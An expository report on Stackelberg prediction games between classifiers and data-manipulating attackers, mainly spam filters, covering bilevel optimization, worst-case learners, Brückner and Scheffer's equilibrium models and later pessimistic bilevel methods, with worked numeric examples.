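# Stackelberg prediction games between classifiers and attackers who manipulate data

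## Spam filters, attackers and the order of moves

A Stackelberg prediction game is a mathematical model of a contest over a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. The learner builds and deploys the classifier. The attacker sees it and then alters inputs so that it puts them in the class the attacker wants. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output first and its rivals respond. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied the idea to machine learning, with email spam as the running example.

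Suppose an email provider trains a filter on last year's messages, each labeled as spam or legitimate, and runs it on this year's. Most learning methods assume that both sets of messages come from the same probability distribution, so that a filter that did well on the old mail will do about as well on the new. Spam senders break this assumption by making this year's spam depend on the filter. *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) describes how they write message templates, which networks of hijacked computers fill in and send, and design the templates to get a low spam score from the filters they expect to meet.

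Credit card fraudsters similarly adjust the amounts they charge and the kinds of shops where they charge them. Brückner also lists drug design, where viruses mutate and become resistant to the treatments a prediction model recommends. Nobody plans these mutations, so an "attacker" need not be a person.

### What the filter computes

A linear classifier represents each email as a list of numbers, x, for instance a 1 or a 0 for each word in a vocabulary, depending on whether the word occurs. Each word also has a weight in a list w, and the email's score, wᵀx, is the sum of the weights of the words that are present. The filter classifies an email as spam if the score is positive and as legitimate if it is negative. Suppose "free" has weight 2, "meeting" has −1.5 and "agenda" has −1. A message that contains only "free" scores 2, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" and "agenda",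 the score drops to −0.5 and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. The altered input is written ẋ.

To train the classifier, the learner chooses w using a loss function, which measures how badly a score fits the true label y (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate mail). Learners use smoother substitutes for the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, because minimizing that loss is computationally intractable in general. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·wᵀx)), is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score when the sign is wrong. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx), also penalizes scores that are right by only a small margin. It is used by the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The squared loss is (wᵀx − y)².

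With n training emails, the learner then minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ℓ is the loss. The second term is the regularization. It charges for large weights, at a rate λ that the learner sets, and so discourages the filter from leaning heavily on some accident of the training data.

The sender in the example leaves the training data alone and changes only the data the filter receives at test time. A different kind of attacker adds doctored examples to the training set so that the learner ends up with a bad w. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes the first as evading the learning process and the second as misleading it. This report treats Stackelberg prediction games as models of evasion, so it assumes that the training data are an accurate record of the past.

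### One game, three solutions

A mathematical game consists of players, the actions available to each, a loss to each player for every combination of actions, an order of moves, and what each player knows when moving. In the invented example below, an email provider picks one of three filters. The word filter scores words only. The link filter also blocks links to unfamiliar sites, which loses some legitimate mail. The known-senders filter accepts mail only from addresses the recipient has written to before, which stops all spam but also a lot of wanted mail.

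The spam senders can leave their messages unchanged, rewrite them to get past the filter (which means dropping the link if the filter checks links), or flood the provider with copied newsletters that sell nothing. Each cell lists the provider's cost from missed spam and lost legitimate mail, followed by the senders' cost. The senders' cost is 5 if the campaign makes no sales, plus 1 if they rewrite or 3 if they flood.

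| | Unchanged | Rewritten | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 1, 4 | 4, 2 | 9, 8 |
| Link filter | 2, 5 | 5, 6 | 8, 8 |
| Known-senders filter | 6, 5 | 6, 6 | 6, 8 |

A best response is the action with the lowest cost to a player, given what the other player does. The senders' best response to the word filter is to rewrite their messages, at a cost of 2, while their best response to either of the other two filters is to leave the messages alone. Rewritten messages get past the link filter and still clutter inboxes, but they sell nothing without a link.

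A provider who follows the minimax strategy looks only at the worst entry in each row (9, 8 and 6) and picks the known-senders filter, which guarantees a cost of at most 6 whatever the senders do. The provider does not consider the senders' own costs.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The only one here is the word filter with rewriting, at a cost of 4 to the provider and 2 to the senders. Flooding is never the senders' best choice, and once it is ruled out, the word filter gives the provider the lowest cost against both of the senders' remaining actions.

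If the provider moves first and the senders can see its choice, the provider is the leader and the senders are the follower. With the word filter, the senders would rewrite their messages and the provider's loss would be 4. With the link filter, rewriting would be pointless, so the senders would leave their messages unchanged and the loss would be 2. With the known-senders filter, the loss would be 6. The provider therefore chooses the link filter, and that choice together with the senders' reply is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The link filter is not a best response to anything the senders can do, so its value comes entirely from discouraging them from rewriting.

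That value depends on commitment, a choice the leader cannot take back. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the commitment must be absolute and visible to the follower. If the provider announced the link filter but could still change it, the senders would realize that the provider could save 1 by switching to the word filter once they left their messages unchanged. So they would rewrite anyway. If they could not see the filter and kept rewriting out of habit, the link filter would cost the provider 5, which is worse than the Nash outcome.

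So far each player has picked one definite action, a pure strategy. A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. If the provider uses the word filter with a probability just under one third and the link filter otherwise, senders who know these probabilities but not which filter was picked still do best to leave their messages unchanged. The provider's expected cost falls to about 1.67.

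These distinctions disappear in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Conitzer shows that if players can randomize, the best strategy to commit to in such a game is also a minimax strategy and a Nash equilibrium strategy. Whether the distinctions matter for spam filtering therefore depends largely on whether the spam sender's gains exactly equal the filter's losses.

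### From worst cases to attackers with their own aims

For some years the order of moves hardly came up, because researchers generally treated spam filtering as a static text classification problem, as Fawcett (2004) complained in *"In vivo" spam filtering*. That same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a formal game between filter and spammer in *Adversarial Classification*. They pointed out that existing methods for data that drift over time were inadequate because they do not let the drift depend on the classifier.

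The starting point was naive Bayes, a common spam filter that combines evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The simulated spammer earns 20 for each spam message that passes and, in the simplest scenario, pays 1 for each word added. For every message, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than the gain. The improved filter reverses this calculation. Given a message that looks innocent, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into this one, and counts the total as evidence of spam.

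Dalvi and colleagues compared an adversary-aware filter with plain naive Bayes on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They penalized false alarms ten times as heavily as missed spam. Naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages when nobody tampered with them. When the spammer could add words, naive Bayes missed all 481 and the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

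The recovery is striking, but the set-up favors the filter. The simulated spammer targets the plain filter and assumes the learner suspects nothing, while the learner knows the spammer's costs and in effect moves last. In a Stackelberg game, the learner moves first and the attacker responds to the filter actually in use, which is harder for the learner.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting to each other, and in the word-adding scenario they never settled on stable strategies. Spammers added innocent-looking words to their messages, the next filter learned to distrust those words, spammers dropped them, and later filters stopped distrusting them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. The paper left open whether such games have equilibria in general.

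Another line of work began slightly earlier and prepared for the worst case. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each class. They chose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error probability over all distributions with those means and covariances.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, imagined an opponent who deletes the K or fewer features whose loss hurts the classifier most on each input. For a given weight vector w, these are the features with the largest values of y·wⱼ·xⱼ, which contribute most to the correct answer. The learner then minimizes the hinge loss after the deletions, a quadratic program that standard software solves efficiently. In a synthetic test, as one highly informative feature was missing from the test data more often, the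 error of an ordinary support vector machine rose, while that of the worst-case classifier stayed roughly constant.

Globerson and Roweis had dead camera pixels and failing sensors in mind as well as spam. Planning for the worst case is a sensible precaution against dead pixels, because it does not require predicting which pixels will fail. Applying the same mathematics to spam assumes that the sender wants the filter to do as badly as possible, which makes the game zero-sum.

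Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) departs from worst-case models, which assume that the attacker's goal is the exact opposite of the filter's. It argues that a filter may minimize its error rate while a spam sender wants revenue, so their aims conflict without being exact opposites. Their 2011 paper adds the case of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details, while the email provider wants to catch as much spam as possible with almost no false alarms. These goals are not exact opposites either. A spam message too garbled to read counts as a full error for the filter but earns its sender nothing. A minimax learner gives up accuracy to guard against such attacks, even though no profit-seeker would make them. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) calls the worst-case assumption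 "overly pessimistic".

The objection seems right for commercial spam, but it has limits, which the 2009 paper acknowledges. Against an opponent who wants to inflict damage, or whose aims are unknown, the minimax strategy still guarantees the learner the smallest worst-case loss. In the table above, a provider who assumed the senders wanted profit and chose the link filter would lose 8 if they flooded the system out of spite. Without the zero-sum assumption, the learner must also estimate the attacker's losses.

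Brückner and Scheffer first proposed a game with simultaneous moves, in which the learner plays a Nash equilibrium. This strategy is sound if the attacker is rational and the equilibrium is unique. In 2011 they added the condition that the attacker must know nothing about the deployed filter before writing the messages, which fails if a sender can probe the filter. So they made the learner the leader, who commits to the filter's parameters w and must allow for an attacker who knows them. (Others had studied games in which the attacker moves first.) Models of physical security already used this order, with a defender who allocates guards or patrols and an attacker who responds. Vorobeychik (2016), in *Adversarial AI*, regards the sequence of moves as the main conceptual advance of those models, because it also applies to very different problems, such as adversarial machine learning.

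The game lasts a single round, although the real contest goes on for years. Brückner defends this simplification on commercial grounds. Spam senders typically rent their networks of hijacked machines and want each campaign to pay for itself, and a provider can hardly let spam through today in the hope of a better filter later. Both sides may learn from earlier rounds, but neither is expected to accept a worse result in the current round for a better one later.

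## How a committed classifier and a replying attacker are modelled

In the invented example with three filters and three kinds of campaign, the provider could check each row of a table to find its best commitment. A real filter has a weight for every word, and senders can rewrite a message in countless ways, so Brückner and Scheffer replaced the table with a cost function for each player and used calculus to look for the equilibrium.

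### The two cost functions

The learner wants a low loss on future mail. Nobody can compute that loss in advance, because the mail depends on how senders react to the filter, so the model uses old mail as a stand-in. The learner takes n past emails and works out what each would look like if its sender had rewritten it in response to the filter w. If the rewritten emails are ẋ₁, …, ẋₙ, the learner's cost is

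Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(wᵀẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This is the usual training objective with ẋᵢ in place of xᵢ. The factors cᵢ add up to 1 and make some emails count more than others. For instance, blocking a legitimate message can seriously damage a provider's business, while a missed spam message uses some storage and processing.

The senders' cost is

Σᵢ dᵢ ℓₐ(wᵀẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/n) Σᵢ ½‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The attacker's loss ℓₐ measures how bad a given spam score is for a sender, and the factors dᵢ, which also add up to 1, give some senders' losses more weight than others'. The second term penalizes manipulation, on the reasoning that a sales pitch loses value as its sender distorts it. It is half the squared distance between each original email and its rewritten version, averaged over all emails and multiplied by the weight ρ. When features are 1 or 0, the squared distance is the number of words added or removed.

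Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, legitimate and abusive, as a single second player, the "data generator", reasoning that senders do not compete with one another and all want their mail delivered. Senders can change the text of a message but not its label, because the recipient decides what counts as spam.

Let R(w) be the set of best responses to w, meaning the rewritten samples that minimize the senders' cost once w is fixed. The learner then solves

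min over w of [ max over ẋ in R(w) of the learner's cost ]

This is a bilevel optimization problem, because one minimization is a constraint of another. The maximum matters only if the attacker has several best replies, in which case the learner prepares for the most harmful one. Brückner points out that this is close to the minimax strategy. The difference is that a minimax learner takes the maximum over every possible reply, not just the attacker's best replies.

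Besides the order of moves, Brückner's thesis assumes that each player minimizes its own cost and that the learner knows both cost functions and all the available actions. The learner therefore needs more information than the attacker. A spam sender needs only w and its own costs, but the learner also has to know ℓₐ, the factors dᵢ and the price ρ, which spam senders don't publish. But the learner doesn't need to know which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because if a Stackelberg game has several equilibria, the leader's cost is the same in all of them. Brückner illustrates this order of moves with a filter that a security company releases at regular intervals for use on people's own computers. Senders can adapt to each version until the next one comes out.

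### Why bilevel problems are hard

The learner has to solve the attacker's problem to evaluate even one candidate filter. To improve the filter, it also has to know how the attacker's solution changes with w, and that solution can change abruptly. Suppose a sender can include or omit a certain word without penalty. The sender omits the word if its weight is 0.001 but includes it if the weight is −0.001, so a tiny change in the filter reverses the reply. In bilevel problems generally, the leader's objective value can jump along with the reply.

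Even when all costs and constraints are linear, the problem is NP-hard, as Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985. A fast algorithm for every such problem would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, show that the problem remains hard when the leader controls only one number between 0 and 1. They construct a follower whose best response gives the digits of that number in base 3. As the number goes from 0 to 1, the follower's variables take every possible combination of yes and no. Finding the leader's best number then amounts to finding a combination that makes a logical formula true, which is a classic hard problem. The problem becomes tractable if the number of follower variables is fixed, but this doesn't help much when a sender can edit thousands of words.

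Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that a bilevel problem built from perfectly smooth functions can still give the leader almost any cost curve, including curves with sudden jumps. The favorable case they identify is when the follower's problem is strongly convex, meaning the follower's cost curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The follower's best response is then unique and typically changes smoothly with the leader's choice.

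The squared distance in the senders' cost provides this curvature. Brückner and Scheffer found that limits on what the attacker can send still cause a problem. If a feature has to stay between 0 and 1, the best response changes smoothly until it reaches a limit and then stays there. The response has a kink at that point, so the derivative that the learner needs does not exist, and they dropped the limits to avoid this.

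### From two problems to one

Theorem 1, the central result of the 2011 paper, turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary optimization problem. It assumes that the attacker's loss is convex and continuously differentiable in the score, and that senders can move a message to any point in feature space.

The senders' cost is a sum in which each rewritten message appears only in its own terms, so every message can be treated separately. If all messages matter equally to the senders (dᵢ = 1/n), the sender of a message x minimizes

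ℓₐ(wᵀẋ, y) + (ρ/2)‖ẋ − x‖²

The first term is convex and the second strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimum, at the point where the gradient is zero:

ℓₐ′(wᵀẋ, y)·w + ρ(ẋ − x) = 0

Here ℓₐ′ is the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the score. Solving for ẋ gives

ẋ = x + τw, with τ = −ℓₐ′(wᵀẋ, y)/ρ

So every message moves along the weight vector w, because a change at right angles to w carries a penalty without changing the score, and no sender would make it. The sender chooses only how far to move the message, given by a single number τ. The reply to a filter therefore has one unknown per message, even for one of the email collections in the 2011 paper, which has 582,100 features.

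The formula for τ contains ẋ, which itself depends on τ. Since the score of the rewritten message is wᵀẋ = wᵀx + τ‖w‖², substituting it gives an equation in τ alone:

τ = −(1/ρ) ℓₐ′(wᵀx + τ‖w‖², y)

As τ grows, the left side rises and the right side never does (because ℓₐ is convex), so the equation has only one solution. If the senders' stakes differ, n·dᵢ/ρ replaces 1/ρ. The learner can now put the new scores into its own cost and add the equations as constraints:

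minimize over w, τ₁, …, τₙ:  Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to τᵢ = −(n·dᵢ/ρ) ℓₐ′(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) for every i

One equation per email now replaces the attacker's minimization. The maximum over tied replies is also gone, because there is only one best point in feature space. Several emails may share that point, but the filter gives them all the same score.

The assumption of unrestricted features is strong. A word is either in an email or not, so emails coded as ones and zeros occupy a finite number of points, but the theorem lets the attacker choose any point in the space. The 2011 paper describes this as a special case of the game. Brückner's thesis calls it a relaxed version, which seems more accurate, since the attacker in the solved problem has options that no real sender has. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*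 (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) later presented a model without the convexity assumption or the unrestricted feature space, but this model has to handle tied best responses again.

The single-level problem is still not convex, because τᵢ multiplies ‖w‖² and each τᵢ itself depends on w. Brückner and Scheffer use sequential quadratic programming, which at each step replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, solves that easier problem and moves to its solution. If the learner's loss is twice continuously differentiable and the attacker's is three times, the method can find a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Roughly, no small step from such a point within the constraints improves the objective to first order.

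The best filter normally satisfies these conditions, but a filter that is only locally best, or even a saddle point, can satisfy them too. The solver may therefore return something other than the equilibrium, even though the theorem characterizes the equilibrium of the relaxed game exactly. Later methods, such as the one in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), find the global optimum when both sides use squared error. Researchers also still use the spam game to test general bilevel solvers. For example, Cao, Zeng and colleagues use it in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026).

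The method also works with kernels. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two emails and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, so the learner never has to write those vectors out. The weight vector becomes a combination of the training emails, w = Σⱼ αⱼφ(xⱼ), where φ(x) is the feature vector of email x. Both quantities in the problem, wᵀφ(xᵢ) and ‖w‖², are then sums of kernel values, so the learner can optimize over the numbers αⱼ and τᵢ. It cannot reconstruct the rewritten emails this way, but it only needs the filter. Brückner and Scheffer found it generally fastest to use the kernel to build a short feature vector for each email, with no more entries than there are training emails, and to solve the original problem with those vectors. Each entry mixes many words, so fractional values seem less strange, but most points in this space still do not correspond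 to any possible email.

### Why large weights can help the attacker

The simplest attacker's loss is the score itself, ℓₐ = wᵀẋ. It suits a sender who just wants a low spam score. Its derivative is 1 everywhere, so with equal stakes τ = −1/ρ for every message. The rewritten message is

ẋ = x − w/ρ

and its score is lower than the original's by ‖w‖²/ρ.

Take a filter with weights (2, 1), a spam message with features (1, 1) and a price ρ = 5. The message originally scores 3. The sender changes it to (0.6, 0.8), which scores 2, so the filter still blocks it. Here is what happens if the learner multiplies both weights by the same number:

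| Weights | Original score | Rewritten message | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 |
| (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | (0.4, 0.7) | 2.25 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | (0.2, 0.6) | 2 |
| (6, 3) | 9 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0 |
| (8, 4) | 12 | (−0.6, 0.2) | −4 |

Against mail that nobody rewrites, all five filters behave identically, because multiplying the weights by a positive number never changes the sign of a score. Once senders respond, the filters differ a great deal. Doubling the weights doubles the original score, but it also makes the sender edit twice as much and doubles the effect of each edit, so the drop is four times as large. Up to a factor of 1.5 the learner gains from larger weights, and beyond that it loses. With the weights tripled, the message lands exactly on the boundary, and with the weights quadrupled it gets through easily. (The negative entries in the last two rows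 are the impossible emails that the theorem allows.)

Brückner and Scheffer show that if the learner trains with the hinge loss against the linear attacker, the resulting classifier is equivalent, for suitable parameters, to an existing one, the support vector machine with uneven margins. The attacker's rewriting lowers scores by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. To have no loss afterwards, a spam message must originally score at least 1 + κ and a legitimate one at most −1 + κ, so spam has to clear the boundary by a wider margin than legitimate mail.

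Li and Shawe-Taylor (2003), in *The SVM With Uneven Margins And Chinese Document Categorisation*, designed that classifier for sorting documents when some categories have very few training examples, a problem with no attacker. On the 30 smallest categories of a standard collection of Reuters news stories, it reached an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.484, while an ordinary support vector machine scored 0. They also proved that, apart from a change of scale, their classifier is an ordinary support vector machine with a shifted threshold.

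If the attacker had a linear loss and the filter had a separate threshold that the learner could set freely, an ordinary support vector machine trained on the old mail would already have the right weights. Every message's score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ, so the learner would only have to lower the threshold by that amount and would have no reason to rely on different words. The filters in the 2011 paper have no separate threshold, which is why the size of the weights matters so much in the table.

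The model is too crude here because it treats honest senders like spammers. A legitimate message that scores −3 under the filter (2, 1) moves to −4, even though it was never in danger of being blocked. The learner could prevent this by setting the factor dᵢ close to zero for legitimate mail, but Brückner and Scheffer didn't know individual senders' stakes and kept all the factors equal.

### Senders who edit only when the filter threatens them

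The logistic loss, ℓₐ = log(1 + exp(wᵀẋ)), largely solves this problem. Its derivative with respect to the score, 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀẋ)), rises from almost 0 for very negative scores to almost 1 for large positive ones, so the attacker hardly moves a message whose score is already low, and never moves any message farther than under the linear loss. With the filter (2, 1) and ρ = 5, the spam message's score falls from 3 to about 2.11, and the legitimate message's score falls from −3 to about −3.05.

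Brückner and Scheffer counted the simulated edits to check whether the model left legitimate mail unchanged. With the penalty for editing set to ρ = 4, the model added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for each legitimate message. At ρ = 64, legitimate messages stayed practically unchanged, while spam messages still gained an average of 7.1 words and lost 8.7. The loss function does not use the labels, so the difference comes entirely from the scores. These counts are the model's predictions, so they are evidence that the mathematics behaves sensibly, but they do not establish that real spam senders edit this much.

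The logistic loss meets all the conditions of the theorem and of the solver, provided that the learner's own loss is smooth enough. But it makes senders put too much effort into hopeless messages. With the same filter and price, the sender lowers a score of 30 by 1, slightly more than a score of 3, although the filter blocks the message scoring 30 either way. A profit-seeking sender would not bother. The simulated spammer of Dalvi and colleagues, for example, edited a message only if the edits would get it through at a worthwhile price. A sender who gives up on hopeless messages needs a loss that levels off at high scores as well as low ones. No such loss is convex, so the assumption that makes the reply unique also rules out a realistic kind of spam sender.

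### An attacker who wants the filter to fail

The third attacker's loss is the negative of the learner's, ℓₐ = −ℓ, with dᵢ = cᵢ. Brückner notes that the game is still not zero-sum unless λ and ρ are both zero, because neither player gains from the other's penalty, which is on edits for the attacker and on large weights for the learner.

This loss has odd consequences when it is applied to all senders. Suppose the learner uses the hinge loss, with the filter (2, 1) and ρ = 5 as before. A legitimate message that scores −0.5 would normally get through, but the worst-case data generator rewrites it so that it scores 0.5 and the filter blocks it. In this model, then, an honest sender goes to the trouble of editing a message to get it rejected. The spam message with a score of 3 stays as it is, because the edit that ρ permits would lower its score only to 2, where the hinge loss is still zero.

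Theorem 1 does not cover this case. If the learner's loss is convex, its negative is not (unless the loss is linear), and the attacker's problem may no longer have a single best solution. Brückner and Scheffer get around this by replacing the price with a budget, so that each message can move at most a distance r. The attacker then maximizes exactly what the learner minimizes, and the two levels merge:

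min over w of  Σᵢ cᵢ · max{ ℓ(wᵀẋ, yᵢ) : ‖ẋ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r } + (λ/2)‖w‖²

For any fixed edit, the learner's loss is convex in w. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so every local minimum of this problem is global. The worst-case game is therefore easier to solve to the optimum than games that meet the theorem's conditions, even though it does not meet them itself.

With the hinge loss, this is a version of the support vector machine for invariances proposed in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007). This method trains a classifier on the worst allowed transformation of each input, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit or "V1agra" in place of "Viagra". The user only has to supply a procedure that finds the worst transformation for the current classifier. In the paper's spam experiment, an opponent could multiply the counts of up to K words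 by factors within a set range. Deleting words, as in the work of Globerson and Roweis, was a special case. For a vocabulary of d words, finding the worst change takes time proportional to d log d.

Replacing the penalty on edits with a budget can change how the attacker edits messages. Brückner argues that for every penalty there is a budget that leads to the same edits. With the hinge loss, however, an attacker who faces a penalty either leaves a message unchanged or moves it by ‖w‖/ρ. This distance depends on the filter's weights w, so a budget that leads to the same edits for one filter may not do so for another.

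In the spam example, at the weights (2, 1), the attacker with the linear loss moves the message by about 0.45, which lowers its score from 3 to 2. An attacker who seeks the lowest possible score with that distance as a fixed budget gets the same result. If the learner triples the weights, the message starts with a score of 9. The attacker with the linear loss then edits three times as much and lowers the score to 0, while the attacker with the fixed budget can lower it only to 6. Under a fixed budget, the score and the drop grow in the same proportion, so multiplying the weights never lets a blocked message through. Large weights are dangerous only if the attacker edits more when the same edit lowers the score further. In the 2011 tests on real email, the worst-case filter did worse than the linear and logistic versions of the game.

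## Attackers with tied options, limited edits or imperfect rationality

In Theorem 1, every message has exactly one best rewrite because the penalty for an edit grows with the square of its size. If the penalty is instead proportional to the size of the edit, or there is no penalty, several rewrites can be equally good for the sender but not equally good for the learner.

### When the sender is indifferent

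Suppose a spam message scores 1 and the filter delivers anything that scores t or less. Delivery raises the sender's payoff by 1, and each unit of editing lowers both the score and the payoff by 1. Getting the message through therefore takes 1 − t units of editing and leaves a net gain of t. The sender edits if t is positive, gives up if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero.

The learner wants the highest threshold that keeps this message out, because a higher threshold blocks less legitimate mail. Say that delivered spam costs the learner 1 and lost legitimate mail costs 0.2 − 0.1t:

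| Threshold t | Sender's reply | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Edits | 1.19 |
| 0 | Either | 0.2 or 1.2 |
| −0.01 | Gives up | 0.201 |
| −0.1 | Gives up | 0.21 |

An optimistic solution assumes that the sender breaks ties in the learner's favor, so the learner sets t = 0 and expects a cost of 0.2. A pessimistic solution assumes that the sender breaks ties against the learner, which raises the expected cost at t = 0 to 1.2, so the learner has to set t below 0. As t approaches 0 from below, the cost gets arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reaches it, so the pessimistic problem has no exact optimum here.

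This hardly matters in practice, since a threshold of −0.001 adds almost nothing to the learner's loss. Misestimating the sender's penalty for editing does far more harm. If the penalty is actually 0.9 per unit, the sender profits from editing at any threshold above about −0.11, and the learner who chose −0.001 loses 1.2. Moving to −0.12 as a precaution would have added only 0.012 in lost legitimate mail.

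Benfield and colleagues argue for pessimism when the attacker moves second, because an attacker has no reason to help the learner. They find optimism more reasonable when the attacker moves first and poisons the training data, because the follower is then the learner, who is not malicious.

### A spammer who writes new messages

Their 2024 model has no price for editing. The attacker doesn't alter existing messages but writes new ones, by choosing how often each word occurs. For each word in each new message, the model draws a random number v between 0 and 1 in advance. The word occurs if v is greater than β, the share of messages without that word. A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful derivative, so the model uses a smooth curve instead:

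½ [tanh(α(v − β)) + 1]

The attacker sets β and the steepness α separately for each word. The learner minimizes the logistic loss on the old mail and the new messages together, while the attacker minimizes the logistic loss on the new messages with the labels swapped.

The attacker's problem is not convex, so a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a best reply. Benfield and colleagues instead define the best replies as those whose cost is no higher than the lowest the attacker can achieve. Under certain assumptions about how the best replies change near the solution, they derive equations that a locally optimal filter must satisfy. For q words there are 5q equations and only 3q + 1 unknowns, so there may be no exact solution. They therefore use the Levenberg–Marquardt method to minimize the sum of squared errors. Each step solves a linear approximation of the equations, with an extra term that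 keeps the step stable.

One of these equations requires that no small change to the filter would improve it while the attacker's messages stay fixed. The paper notes that the equations are also necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium of the min-max problem. This is a weakness in a method for leaders, because it would reject a commitment like the link filter in the first example, which was not a best response to anything the senders did. The assumptions behind the equations rule out such cases, but spam filtering may not satisfy those assumptions.

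The paper's case for ties is also weaker than it looks. To prove that the attacker can have several best replies, it gives two settings of α and β with the same cost, but both generate the same message. The learner's loss is therefore the same for both, so pessimism about which one the attacker chooses makes no difference.

Benfield and colleagues used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million real and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items of each collection, described by their 1,000 most common words, and tested on each later year separately. They measured performance with P4, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for both classes, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that calls everything spam.

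On email up to 2001, the new model was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression. From 2003 it beat Brückner and Scheffer's model on email every year. On the reviews, it lost to that model from 2004 to 2006, then matched or beat it every year from 2007. But these results count a year in the new model's favour if it did this well with at least one of the seven amounts of generated data tested, which ranged from 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set. A provider would have to choose the amount before seeing next year's mail. The reviews from 2012 to 2014 are better evidence, because the new model won with every amount.

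Small amounts, 5% or 7.5%, worked best. With 25%, the filter did worst in every year of email but one. The results also depended heavily on the solver's starting values of β. Copying the word frequencies of a random sample of real messages was the most reliable choice. In effect, the starting point partly replaced the older model's penalty for editing, since nothing else kept the attacker's messages close to real ones.

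### Edits that keep the meaning

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, put this restriction into the model itself. They represent each message as a vector produced by BERT, a language model from Google that places texts with similar meanings in similar directions. The attacker starts with m real messages and may change each one only as long as

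(ẋ·x) / (‖ẋ‖ ‖x‖) ≥ δ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

The paper's example is a spam message warning that the reader's account has been compromised and asking for a click to recover it. A reworded version, which says the account is in danger and asks for a click to fix it, gets past a simple classifier. Its similarity to the original is 0.992, and the attacker's loss is 0.869. An unrestricted attacker would prefer a string of random letters, which has a lower loss of 0.443 but conveys nothing to the reader. The string's similarity to the original is only 0.735, so a minimum similarity of δ = 0.9 rules it out.

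The learner now has to know how much real attackers change their data. Benfield and colleagues suggest measuring the similarity between the original and altered versions of an attack, but concede that a provider is unlikely to have earlier drafts of a spam message. Without both versions, the learner has to try several values of δ and see which works best.

The limits also complicate the equations, because for each message either the attacker has used up the allowed change or the limit doesn't affect the solution. The paper expresses this condition with the function √(a² + b²) − a − b, which is zero exactly when a and b are both nonnegative and at least one of them is zero. The Levenberg–Marquardt method can then treat the condition as one more equation.

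In tests on the same two collections, both the restricted and the unrestricted models beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year. The model of Brückner and Scheffer did worse than both on email in every year except 2006, and it struggled to beat ordinary training on the reviews. Again, though, this comparison uses the best settings for each year. In the runs that varied one setting at a time, the typical P4 score stayed within about 0.02 of the ordinary classifier's in every year.

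The restricted model's clearer benefit is that its scores varied much less than the unrestricted model's across 100 random starting points. The loosest limit, δ = 0.9, had the lowest median scores, so overestimating the attacker's freedom lowered performance here too.

A limit on cosine similarity does not restrict the length of the attacker's vector ẋ. Doubling every entry of ẋ doubles the score but leaves the similarity unchanged. An attacker who can get the score below zero can therefore lower it without bound by scaling up ẋ, so the attacker has no best reply.

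The gap is more serious in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025), which applies the same limit to predicted numbers. In its main example, a homeowner lies about the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. The surveyor's model predicts a price wᵀx, and the owner wants the prediction to be as close as possible to a target above the true price. The owner can reach any such target with a similarity of 1 by inflating every feature in the same proportion, provided the model initially gives the house a positive value. The surveyor's error on that house is then the same whatever the weights are, so under exact play the surveyor has little reason to depart from ordinary regression. Any improvement has to come from the particular lies the solver happens to find.

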